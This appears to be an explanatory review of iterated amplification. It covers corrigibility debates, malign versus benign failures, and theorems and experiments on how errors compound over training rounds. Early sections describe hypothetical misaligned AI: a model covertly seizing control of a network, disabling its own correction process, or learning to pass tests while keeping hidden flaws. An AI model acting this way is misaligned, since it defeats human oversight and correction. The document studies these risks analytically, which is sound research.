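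In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answers to separate objections might not fit together, and that he could see no single concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. The voting threshold gives one reason to take this seriously. Smaller questions are safer to read, but an answer then needs more of them, and each voter has less context for recognising a bad proposal. A workable setting may still exist, but someone has to show that the parts work together, which testing each one separately wouldn't do.

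### Which failures have to be ruled out

Many of the pessimistic calculations treat all errors alike, but Christiano divides them into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system meets something new, doesn't know how to handle it and performs badly, for example by producing a garbled transit plan. Such a failure can still be expensive. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but uses its abilities for a goal nobody intended, for example by producing a well-made plan that secretly gives it control of the network. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, and that malign ones might be rare enough to rule out.

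For benign failures, Christiano's answer to distribution shift is to keep training. Yudkowsky had argued that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network, leaves irregularities in what the network learns, so that some ordinary-looking inputs will produce bad behaviour, and that a system searching hard for unusual plans will tend to find them. Christiano agreed that this would be a problem if someone trained a model on normal inputs and then used it in a powerful search. But iterated amplification trains the model on the strange inputs that the system itself generates, so the training data changes as those inputs change, and the model can catch up.

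This answer works only if the labels on the new data are good enough and the model doesn't do something irreversible before it has learned from them. Christiano worried mainly about the second condition, since a model could respond to a new situation by disabling the process meant to correct it. He therefore wanted models to stay well clear of anything that might be catastrophic, even if this made them too cautious. He hoped that this would be much easier than getting every answer right, and that researchers could train models to do it.

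Wei Dai pressed Christiano on what continued training could guarantee. Some theorems limit how many more mistakes a learner makes over a long sequence than the best model of a given type. If a learner has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than such a limit allows, its next 1,000 answers could all be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano agreed, and he added that after training ends, a model could perform arbitrarily badly until someone supplied corrective data.

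He proposed using average performance differently, by having the amplified system test whether model B is safe. If the system gets 10 per cent of the tests wrong, that doesn't mean B is dangerous on a tenth of its inputs, and further tests can make up for the faulty ones. But good average performance leads to worst-case safety this way only if the tests have different blind spots. If the tester and B are descended from the same earlier model, they may share a blind spot.

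Christiano had another reason to think malign failures are easier to find. To pursue a bad goal competently, a model must use abilities it acquired in training. Those abilities must have been active on training inputs, so researchers may be able to find the relevant machinery without guessing the exact situation where it would cause harm. He hoped to combine such inspection with adversarial training and formal verification, but considered the whole argument very subtle. He also said that if nobody could prevent malign failures in the worst case, he would seriously doubt whether aligned machine learning was feasible.

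Christiano acknowledged that the boundary between the two kinds of failure isn't always clear. Suppose a system guesses what a person wants and searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies its guess. If the guess is slightly wrong, the search works against the person, turning an ordinary prediction error into a malign failure. He thought corrigible systems might separate the two more clearly, but he called this hope highly speculative.

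### An overseer who stays ahead

A person checking a much more capable model may miss dangerous behaviour, but in iterated amplification many copies of the current model help with the checking. Christiano thought an overseer with this help could realistically recognise a malign output, or understand internal workings of a model that would baffle an unaided human. He believed earlier researchers were pessimistic partly because they had pictured the model as much smarter than its overseer.

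The advantage is plausible for tasks that can be split among many copies. But more capable help doesn't automatically make H a better judge. If the copies share a false belief, H may receive many detailed reports that all rest on it. Yudkowsky also doubted that written reasoning contains everything that makes an intelligent system work. A person who can talk about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something important, and checking the stated steps won't reveal what happens in the unstated ones.

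### Whether a helpful model repairs itself

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano makes an argument that he calls an important part of his optimism about amplification. Most agents would want to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on, and later agents might distort it further. A corrigible agent would instead want its successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the rough version to improve. Corrigible agents with somewhat different faults would therefore move towards the same acceptable result. Christiano calls this a basin of attraction, and compares the path through it to the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep does no harm.

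If he is right, this answers part of Armstrong's objection that the property to be preserved changes every round. An intention to help and to remain correctable could stay the same while the tasks and options change. Values may still drift during amplification, but as long as the system stays corrigible, it will keep trying to notice and correct the drift.

Christiano also thought the starting point would be fairly easy to reach. A model doesn't need a detailed picture of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. More capable models should predict this better. He contrasted such a model with one that accepts correction only because it believes it and the overseer have the same long-term goals. In that case, a slight difference between their goals could turn them into adversaries.

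The argument has a gap on distribution shift. Christiano said that it mostly applies on the training distribution and that it was not at all formal. He accepted that corrigibility, because the model has to learn it, could itself fail on unfamiliar inputs and so could not adequately protect against such failures. Self-repair may keep small errors from accumulating, but only if something else ensures that the tendency to repair survives the shift.

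Yudkowsky doubted that a system would keep deferring to someone with different aims as it became better at reasoning. He compared deference to a belief that 51 is a prime number. Someone could in principle design a highly intelligent mind that always believed this, but almost everything else the mind learned about arithmetic would count against the belief. Christiano instead expected corrigibility to shape how the model reasons at every step, so there would be no single principle for the model to reconsider and reject.

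The self-repair argument doesn't depend on iterated amplification. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) distinguishes two foundations of Christiano's work: agents that do what their supervisors would approve of, and the training algorithms of iterated amplification. A person can therefore believe that such agents are possible and still doubt that iterated amplification would produce one.

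Jeremy Gillen made a more recent case against self-repair in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They will find and fix the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that they need to understand how the storm will differ from the lake. An AI that has helped with ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself is similarly far from the system its developers first tested. Once they have fixed every visible fault, they can learn little more from testing, although faults that only a later shift would expose remain.

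Gillen thinks machine learning makes this worse, because developers can usually remove bad behaviour by training against examples of it, without knowing whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test. A helpful AI could point out flaws it notices in itself, but it would be guessing about most future shifts, much as its developers are. He gives the example of someone who seeks approval from an imagined mentor. This may keep them well behaved for years, until they become clever enough to win every argument with that mentor.

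Gillen concludes that the intended corrigibility is almost certain not to survive. He imagined many flaws that would pass every available test, then roughly estimated how likely they were. He admits that searching for possible flaws can exaggerate the danger, so his method is better evidence that the problem exists than that failure is nearly certain. Still, he persuaded Max Harms, who had built his own alignment proposal around the basin idea and now says that it hides a difficulty. Two systems can be similarly corrigible yet very different inside, so the last improvement might require a new design that carries new risks.

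Some readers defended a weaker version of self-repair. One asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which a model has begun to notice a problem in itself and still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen but thought many such changes would be sudden, as when a person realizes they no longer believe in a rule and drops it at once. The reader replied that habits can outlast a change of mind by years, and that people often lose a religious faith in stages, with doubts they could mention to someone along the way. In iterated amplification, this kind of self-repair depends largely on whether a model changes slowly enough for at least one round of checking to fall within the middle stage.

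## What has been proved about error growth over rounds

Both sides of the dispute base their calculations on assumed rates of failure and repair. Researchers have proved how fast error can grow in loops simpler than iterated amplification. Some theorems allow exponential growth, others allow only a steady rise, and a few show that the error levels off. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the inputs change and how much can be learned about the correct labels from unlabelled data.

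### How a small error can double

Gradual domain adaptation is the problem of keeping a classifier accurate as its inputs slowly change, without new labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the first useful upper bound on the error of self-training in this setting. A classifier first learns from labelled examples drawn from D_0. In round t, the current classifier labels fresh examples from D_t, and a new classifier trains on those pseudo-labels. The loop has no overseer and no task decomposition, so it isolates the effect of a model labelling shifting inputs by itself.

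The theorem covers classifiers that give each input x a score w·x + b, where w has length at most R, and answer "positive" or "negative" according to the score's sign. The measure of error is ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer whose score is at least 1 away from zero, and between 0 and 1 for a right answer whose score is closer to zero. The share of wrong answers is therefore never more than the average loss. Kumar and colleagues assume that no input moves further than ρ in one round, where ρR is below 1, that the balance between the two labels stays the same, and that every round has some classifier with a loss of at most α*.

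If the classifier has loss L in one round, its successor's loss in the next is at most

2L/(1 − ρR) + α* + a sampling term that shrinks like 1/√n,

where n is the number of unlabelled examples per round. The first term comes from counting the pseudo-labels that can be wrong. Moving an input by ρ changes its score by at most ρR, so the old classifier can only mislabel inputs whose margin was ρR or less. Each of those already had a loss of at least 1 − ρR, so they make up at most L/(1 − ρR) of the total. The 2 is there because wrong pseudo-labels can do harm twice. They can make a good classifier look worse in training than it is, and they can make the classifier that training selects look better than it is.

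Over T rounds, the bound becomes β^(T+1) times the sum of the starting loss α₀ and the sampling term, where β = 2/(1 − ρR). If ρR is 0.1, β is about 2.2. With unlimited data and a starting loss of 1 per cent, the bound is then 4.9 per cent after one round and 24 per cent after three. After five rounds it exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer excludes any possible value.

β is never below 2, so this bound at least doubles every round even if the inputs hardly move. That overstates the danger when they don't move at all. For a distribution that stays the same, Kumar and colleagues prove a much lower limit of α₀(T + 1), or 6 per cent after five rounds in the same example. Distribution shift therefore makes a real difference in this theory, since exponential growth is possible with it and impossible without it.

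The same paper also gives an example in which the loss grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Each input is a single number, and the classifier calls every number above zero positive. Half the examples are truly negative and sit at −10. The rest are truly positive and nearly all sit at 1, but a small group sits to the left of zero, where the classifier mislabels it. Over two rounds, a second group half as large drifts from 1 to 0.5 and then across zero to join the first. Every two rounds after that, another group does the same, each twice the size of the one before. If the loss starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 1.5 per cent after two rounds, 2.5 per cent after four and 16.5 per cent after ten. A classifier trained on true labels would make no mistakes, so all of this growth is compounding.

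Existing mistakes allow new ones by holding the boundary in place. When a group reaches 0.5, a boundary further to the left would classify it with a larger margin, but would contradict the pseudo-labels on the examples that have already crossed zero. As long as those examples outnumber the new group, the boundary stays where it is and the new group crosses too. The number of mistakes can therefore roughly double with each new group, but not grow faster. Kumar and colleagues put the misplaced examples at −0.1, where the construction fails because a boundary further to the left fits the pseudo-labels better and removes the mistakes. Putting them at −0.49 fixes the construction without changing the conclusion.

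Ordinary data are unlikely to drift in groups of exactly the right size. In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to classify school portraits by gender, using portraits from 1905 to 1935. It classified 98 per cent of other portraits from those years correctly, but only 75 per cent of portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this to 77 per cent, and self-training on portraits from the intervening years in order raised it to 84 per cent. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the gradual method raised accuracy from 32 to 88 per cent. Errors did build up, since neither network kept its original accuracy, but both still classified most of the shifted images correctly.

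These gains depended on regularisation, which restricts how a model can fit its training data. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, accuracy was 84 per cent with regularisation and 46 per cent without it, and more data barely narrowed the gap. An unrestricted classifier can fit its predecessor's labels perfectly by making the same predictions, so training on those labels need not change it. The classifier then repeats its predecessor's mistakes and does not adapt to the shift.

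### When growth is only linear

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied the same loop and proved a bound that adds error each round instead of multiplying it. If the first classifier has error ε₀, the error after T rounds is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n)

plus a small term of roughly 1/√(nT). The O means that the expression leaves out constant factors. Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between one round's distribution and the next. In its simplest form, this is how far examples have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. TΔ is therefore the total length of the path from D_0 to D_T. The T/√n term arises because each new classifier learns its predecessor's behaviour from only n examples.

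It is easiest to see why the errors add when the new classifier can copy the old one. With enough data the two nearly agree, so the error rises mainly because the inputs have shifted. Wang and colleagues show that a shift can change any such classifier's error by at most a constant times the size of the shift. If the hidden constants are 1, Δ is 0.005 and n is a million, each round adds at most 0.6 percentage points, ignoring the small extra term. An error of 1 per cent then grows to at most about 4 per cent after five rounds.

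The two results are compatible because "linear" here means linear in the length of the path. Kumar and colleagues limit how far each example moves, but not how many move. In their doubling example, each drifting group is twice as large as the last, so Δ grows exponentially along with the error. After ten rounds, with the repaired positions, 15.5 per cent of the examples have each moved 1.49, so the path length is about 0.23. The error has risen by 0.155, which is consistent with the linear bound. If Δ stays about the same from round to round, the bound rules out exponential growth.

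The linear bound doesn't show that self-training helps. By the same reasoning, a classifier that never adapts has an error of at most ε₀ plus a constant times the direct distance from D_0 to D_T. He, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a path through intermediate distributions can't be shorter than the direct one, so up to constant factors, the bound for self-training is no better than the bound for not adapting. The linear bound does limit the damage that repeated self-labelling can cause, which is what matters for compounding.

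The bound also suggests a best number of rounds between a fixed start and a fixed destination. More rounds give the learner more examples in total, which shrinks the 1/√(nT) term, but each round adds another copying error of about 1/√n. Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including the portraits and the rotated digits, and averaged over 20 runs. The final error fell and then rose as they increased T. In iterated amplification, however, additional rounds are usually for reaching harder questions, so this result gives little guidance on when to stop.

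The kind of shift also matters, and average distance does not measure it. Kumar and colleagues repeated the digits experiment without gradual rotation, instead replacing another twentieth of the nearly upright digits in each round with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training then reached only 33.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as training directly on the rotated digits, even though no path is shorter than this one when Δ is the average distance moved. Small changes to every input are much easier to follow than a growing minority of very different inputs. A new kind of question entering D_t may resemble such a minority.

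Researchers have since extended the additive result to other settings. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025) proves a version for data arranged as graphs, where the final error is at most the sum of the starting error, a fixed amount per round, and a multiple of the path length. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar bound, which requires that the correct labels of most inputs change little between rounds. Iterated amplification should meet that condition, since the shift in its questions is a covariate shift.

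### When the error levels off

Error can stay low indefinitely if the unlabelled inputs show where the boundary belongs. Kumar and colleagues prove this for two round clusters of equal spread, one for each label. The clusters' centres may move only a limited amount per round, and they must stay far enough apart that a small shift can't be mistaken for the clusters swapping places. With unlimited data and a nearly optimal starting classifier, self-training then recovers the best possible classifier in every round, because the best boundary runs through the gap between the clusters, which is visible without labels. The proof assumes that each update finds the best solution near the previous classifier, and the paper doesn't show that ordinary self-training will do so.

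In *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024) give a single condition that separates error that grows over rounds from error that levels off. They assume that every round's data belong to a known family of distributions. Let g(r) be the lowest error that a classifier can guarantee on every member of that family within distance r of the current distribution. An error of u in one round then becomes at most g(2λu + η) in the next, where η is the distance between consecutive distributions and λ is the weight that the distance measure gives to a changed label.

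If g rises steeply, old errors multiply. If it starts at α and rises by at most 1/(3λ) for each unit of r, at most two thirds of the old error carries over, so the error never exceeds 3(α + η/(3λ)), however many rounds there are. This bound follows the formula d/(1 − m) for a loop with correction, with m = 2/3. For two clusters whose centres are always at least nine standard deviations from the midpoint between them, Saberi and colleagues guarantee an error of at most about 1.1 per cent in every round, if each shift is small enough.

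Their algorithm is more cautious than plain self-training because it prepares each classifier for the worst nearby distribution that the family allows. The designers also have to know the family. If they can't rule out other distributions, the guarantee fails and the bound grows exponentially. Questions in ordinary language don't obviously fall into a family like this. For example, a list of unanswered questions about a transit system may show which topics are related but not which answers are right.

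A model can also correct itself by revising its previous answer. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses the effect of repeatedly distilling these revisions into the model's first attempt. Suppose each new attempt fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. With repeated attempts, accuracy tends towards f/(f + b), whatever it was at the start. If f is 30 per cent and b is 5 per cent, this limit is about 86 per cent, so a model that starts at 60 per cent improves and one that starts at 95 per cent gets worse. In general, distillation improves the first attempt only if f(1 − a) is greater than b × a, where a is the model's current accuracy.

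In this model the error can't grow without limit, because there is always some chance of repairing it. But f and b are constants in the proof. If harder questions make mistakes more difficult to notice, f falls and accuracy settles at a lower level.

### When early answers determine later inputs

In these self-training theorems, the model doesn't affect which inputs come next, but in amplification it does, because the overseer's second subquestion may depend on the model's answer to the first. Research on imitation learning, where a learner watches an expert carry out a task and then has to perform it alone, deals with this problem.

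*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task has S steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in situations that the expert reaches. After one mistake, it may be in a situation that the expert never demonstrated, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The learner can therefore make as many as S²ε mistakes on average. With 100 steps and ε at 0.1 per cent, this is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one mistake never led to another. The paper also cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. With the same S and ε, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 mistakes on average.

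DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) reduces this cost by asking the expert about the situations that the learner actually reaches. The learner attempts the task, the expert states what it would have done at each point, and these labels are added to the earlier training data. A new learner trains on all the data and tries again. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uSε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

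If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and the limit on mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task. In the same example, the limit is 0.2 mistakes when u is 2. If one action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as S, and the advantage disappears. The theorem therefore doesn't help with the irreversible actions that worried Christiano most.

Iterated amplification resembles DAgger in that it trains on questions that arise while the system is running. This supports Christiano's claim that continued training lets a model catch up with unfamiliar inputs. But DAgger's labels come from a fixed expert who doesn't depend on the learner, while the overseer in iterated amplification answers with the help of the model being trained. Collecting the right questions therefore doesn't ensure that the labels are correct.

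*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. The learner is trained to give high probability to the expert's actions, instead of only to minimize the number of disagreements. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps, and that it can represent the expert exactly. The extra cost then grows linearly with the length of the task. If the total possible cost has a fixed upper limit, as when an answer is either right or wrong, the extra cost does not depend on the length. Under these conditions, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches brings no further improvement in general.

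The assumption about exact representation may matter most for distillation, which has to compress a tree of calls into a single call. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), learners imitate experts who see information hidden from the learners. The error of plain imitation rose strongly with the length of the task, and DAgger's error rose less. The experiments suggest that this happens more because the learner cannot represent the expert than because it has too few examples. For tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that no change to the learning procedure can avoid exponential compounding in general. Compounding tends to be milder when the set of actions is finite, as it is for a language model choosing its next word.

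*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of an imperfect overseer. The expert takes the correct action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts at random according to some noise distribution. The learner tries to match the expert without the noise. If it only sees complete demonstrations, the number it needs grows roughly in proportion to (1 − η)^−(S+2), where S is the number of steps, because hardly any long demonstration is free of mistakes. This factor is about 190 with 5 per cent noise and 100 steps, and about 24,000 with 1 per cent noise and 1,000 steps.

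If the learner can ask the noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the number of attempts it needs grows at most polynomially in S. Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training models on two tasks. One was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher whose steps were corrupted 20 per cent of the time, and the other was solving school mathematics problems, with a very erratic teacher. On both tasks, training on the learner's own attempts worked much better than training on the teacher's.

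This is encouraging for iterated amplification if the overseer makes occasional slips. The theorem doesn't cover an overseer who always makes the same mistake on the same question, because it requires the correct action to have a good chance of appearing in every situation. For example, the rule that turns 1160 + 2245 into 33105 gives that answer every time, so asking again adds no information.

### When retraining settles down

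In iterated amplification, the model affects its next training data through both the subquestions and the labels. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies systems whose predictions change the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, making default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, and the process repeats.

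A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope doesn't change abruptly.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has one clear minimum.
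- The data don't respond too strongly to the model.

The last condition is that sκ is below 1, where s is the greatest distance the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit, and κ is the ratio of the loss's smoothness to its minimum curvature. When all three conditions hold, retraining two models once leaves them at most sκ times as far apart as before, so every starting point leads to the same stable model. At sκ = 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance to that model about a thousandfold. If any one of the conditions fails, the process may never settle. For example, when the loss is linear, the model can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it.

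Retraining can also converge to a setting that isn't the best one. In an example from the paper, a model has one parameter θ, and its predictions influence the results of a biased coin. Retraining replaces θ with μ + sθ, where μ is the effect that would exist without the model and s is the strength of the model's influence. If both μ and s are 0.2, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. The setting with the lowest loss on the data it produces is 0.33. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the gap between stable and best settings is small when the data respond weakly to the model.

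In this theory, even the best setting is only the best at predicting the data that result from using it. For a bank those data are real defaults, but in iterated amplification they are answers given by the overseer and copies of the model. A loop could therefore be stable while every copy shares a false belief, because the belief leads to labels that match it.

The losses of large neural networks aren't strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the networks will settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without strong convexity, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute, so it studies mixtures, in which the system picks at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves directly that stable mixtures exist.

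Reusing examples from earlier rounds also makes retraining converge for a wider range of problems, and often faster, as Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects this theory to language models trained on generated text, where fresh or accumulated human data can have a similar stabilising effect.

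### How far the theorems reach

Each theorem covers only part of the iterated amplification loop. The results on gradual self-training assume a sequence of input distributions set before the loop begins, but in iterated amplification, errors can change that sequence. The work on imitation and performative prediction allows for this, but relies on a fixed expert or on real outcomes.

The self-training theorems also mostly concern two labels, where an answer can be wrong in only one way and distance from the boundary is a natural measure of safety. Open-ended answers can be wrong in many ways. This may help an overseer who compares answers from several copies, since independent mistakes will rarely agree, but an answer such as a transit plan has no score from which to read a margin. Applying the linear bound would also require a measure of distance between questions, and it isn't obvious how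 far an eight-digit sum is from a four-digit one.

The most important difference is the source of the labels. In the self-training theorems, the previous model labels each example on its own. In iterated amplification, an overseer combines several of that model's answers and may repair mistakes, which could keep the error far below these bounds. Without repair, however, making ten calls per answer, as in the earlier example, multiplies a small error rate almost tenfold in one round, compared with a factor of 2.2 in the example from Kumar and colleagues, so their exponential bound is not a worst case for iterated amplification. Shin and colleagues' distinction between component error and composition error addresses this difference more directly.

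| Result | What it assumes | What iterated amplification does |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound, Kumar and colleagues | Two labels, linear classifiers, inputs fixed in advance, and no input moving far in one round | Gives open-ended answers with neural networks; answers affect later subquestions, and new kinds of question can appear suddenly |
| Linear bound, Wang and colleagues | Two labels, inputs fixed in advance, labels from the previous model alone; steady growth only if Δ is steady | Uses labels from an overseer and several copies; Δ may rise as questions get harder |
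| Bounded error, Saberi and colleagues | A known family of distributions in which unlabelled inputs help to locate the boundary | Uses questions that may reveal little about their answers |
| Constant repair, *Beyond Self-Consistency* | Fixed chances of repairing and spoiling an answer | May change both chances as the questions shift |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | A fixed expert who labels the situations that the learner reaches; a small u if mistakes are recoverable | Labels the questions that arise, but with help from the model in training; some actions may be irreversible |
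| Imitation without quadratic growth, Foster and colleagues | A fixed expert whom the learner can represent exactly | Compresses many calls into one, and imitates a different team each round |
| Noisy expert, Sriraman and colleagues | Random mistakes, with a good chance of the correct action in every situation | May repeat the same mistake whenever a question comes up |
| Stable retraining, Perdomo and colleagues | A smooth, strongly convex loss, and data that respond weakly to the model | Trains networks without such a loss, and moves on to harder questions by design |

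## Experiments with labels composed from easier subproblems

A few experiments build a label from several answers, a step that the self-training theorems leave out. They use tasks with known answers, so the researchers could check afterwards how many labels were right.

### The first test of the loop

Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on five puzzles: applying a permutation many times, working out a variable defined through a chain of other variables, adding up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a graph of one-way links, and finding which group a point belongs to. H, a hand-written program, supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correctly labelled examples. The loop learned almost as quickly as supervised learning but used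 about twice as much computation per question.

The model answered at random at first, so nearly all the early labels for hard questions must have been wrong. The loop could not have recovered if errors only multiplied from round to round. It recovered because H could look up basic facts without error, such as where the permutation sends an item in one step. The researchers also discarded each label after only about ten uses, so correct labels replaced the wrong ones level by level as the model improved.

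H also caught some mistakes. In the distance puzzle, it checked that a suggested next point was linked to the starting point. In all five puzzles, it could return a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. To steady the training, the researchers took subanswers from an average of the model's recent versions. Accuracy dropped each time they enlarged the puzzles, and they did so again only after the model matched at least 85 per cent of its training labels.

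This shows that the loop can be stable under favourable conditions. H never made a mistake, and the researchers chose the question distribution by hand so that every subquestion came up reasonably often. They wrote that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

Richard Möhn began to test the first of these conditions in 2019. He planned to add overseer failures to the 2018 code and find out when the loop makes them more common and when it makes them rarer. One early result was encouraging: a tiny model trained on easy tasks learned to be more reliable than the team it imitated, as would happen if distillation copied only some of the errors in its labels. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes. Möhn had funding for nine months, and in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) he writes that his results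 weren't obviously good enough to secure more. The project weakly suggests that distillation can filter out errors, but it provides no estimate of how failure rates change over rounds.

### A model that splits its own sums

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) had a language model both split the problems and answer them. They first gave it correct examples of sums with up to six digits, worked in two ways. In the fast way, the model writes the answer at once. In the slow way, it adds the last digit of each number and writes down the shorter sum that remains. After these examples, they gave it no more correct answers. In each round, the model used slow steps to label sums one digit longer, then trained on those labels until it could do the sums the fast way.

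After 22 such rounds, the model could add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 88 per cent at 30 digits, 52 per cent at 32 and 2 per cent at 34. Training stopped because errors had accumulated, a process Zhang and Parkes call error avalanching. They found that without safeguards it ruins performance within a few rounds.

The researchers used two safeguards. The model simplified each sum up to five times, guessed the full answer after each step, and took the most common guess. A slip in the fourth step can't affect the first three guesses, so the guesses don't all go wrong together. The model also solved every sum with the two numbers swapped, and the researchers discarded the pair if the answers differed. This catches random slips but not every consistent mistake. For example, the joining rule that turns 1160 + 2245 into 33105 gives the same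 wrong answer for 2245 + 1160.

The result comes mainly from one training run, although a smaller model reached 24 digits in a similar run. It suggests that checking a model's own answers against each other can keep errors low for many rounds in a task as regular as addition, but may only postpone the failure.

### Label accuracy by round

Shin and colleagues examined the labels. Each round of their algorithm starts with a set of harder problems, and the researchers supply a way to split each one. The latest model answers the parts in order, using earlier answers in later questions when needed. A composition rule combines the answers into a label. A filter may then discard the label based on its structure or the predicted answers, but it never uses the correct answer to the whole problem. The next model trains on the remaining labels and on easier examples like those used in the initial training.

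The experiments used three controlled tasks and networks of 14 million parameters. In the first task, the model finds a route through a chain of rooms drawn as a text grid, and the chain grows from one room to 13. The second is addition by joining blocks, and the numbers grow from 7 digits to 23. In the third, the model finds the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the strings grow from 10 symbols to 83. The label for a long string is the longer of the runs that the model found in its two halves.

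Two other tasks used pretrained language models. In one, the model wrote Bash pipelines, which are short programs that pass text through a series of commands. In the other, it answered questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question depends on two to four facts. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the models' own direct answers to the same problems.

| Task | Rounds | Correct composed labels, first and last round | Correct direct labels, first and last round | Final accuracy with composed labels | Final accuracy with direct labels |
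|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | 12 | 99.1%, 93.8% | 0%, 0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Addition, no filter | 8 | 38.0%, 3.2% | 0%, 0% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Addition, filtered | 8 | above 96% throughout | 0%, 0% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Longest run, no filter | 8 | 94.5%, 89.5% | 87.1%, 54.9% | 97.0% | 75.9% |
| Longest run, filtered | 8 | above 96% throughout | 87.1%, 54.9% | 97.6% | 75.9% |
| Bash pipelines | 3 | 90.6%, 80.6% | 7.9%, 0.5% | 88.1% | 11% or less |
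| MuSiQue, largest model | 3 | 65.2%, 70.5% | 53.2%, 46.1% | 54% | about 37% |

The final accuracies are averages over problems harder than those in the initial training. Composed labels were more accurate than direct ones in every round of every task, although nearly all labels of both kinds were wrong by the end of unfiltered addition. A badly chosen baseline doesn't explain the advantage in addition, because the direct method gained at most one digit when the researchers gave it the length filter that Lee and colleagues had used. Composition with its own filter reached 23 digits with at least 97 per cent accuracy at every length.

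### Where wrong labels come from

Among the labels that pass the filter, let ρ be the share that are wrong. Let ε be the share for which the model got at least one part wrong, and ξ the share that would be wrong even if every part were right. Shin and colleagues prove that

ρ ≤ ε + ξ.

If every part is right, the label is the one perfect subanswers would have produced, so it can be wrong only if the rule fails. Every wrong label therefore involves a wrong part, a failure of the rule, or both. The sum of the two shares is an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, since it can count some labels twice. This holds even if mistakes aren't independent.

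By the same reasoning, ε is at most the sum of the error rates of the parts. How close it comes to that sum depends on how much the errors overlap. In an example from the paper, a problem has ten parts and the model gets each right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors on all ten parts fall on the same problems, 90 per cent of the labels are correct, but if every problem has exactly one wrong part, no labels are correct.

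Composed labels are sure to be more accurate than direct ones if ε + ξ is smaller than the model's error rate when it answers the same problems directly. This condition is often easy to meet because the direct error rate is so high. In the first round of Bash training, 92 per cent of direct labels were wrong, so composition could have introduced many more errors than it did and still have improved the labels.

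Shin and colleagues found three ways in which composition fails, the first of which is unreliable parts. They started the grid task from models trained for different lengths of time. A model that solved 99.4 per cent of single rooms averaged 80.9 per cent on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9 per cent of single rooms averaged only 19.4 per cent on the chains. The corridors force every route through fixed points, so ξ is zero and every wrong label contains a room solved wrongly.

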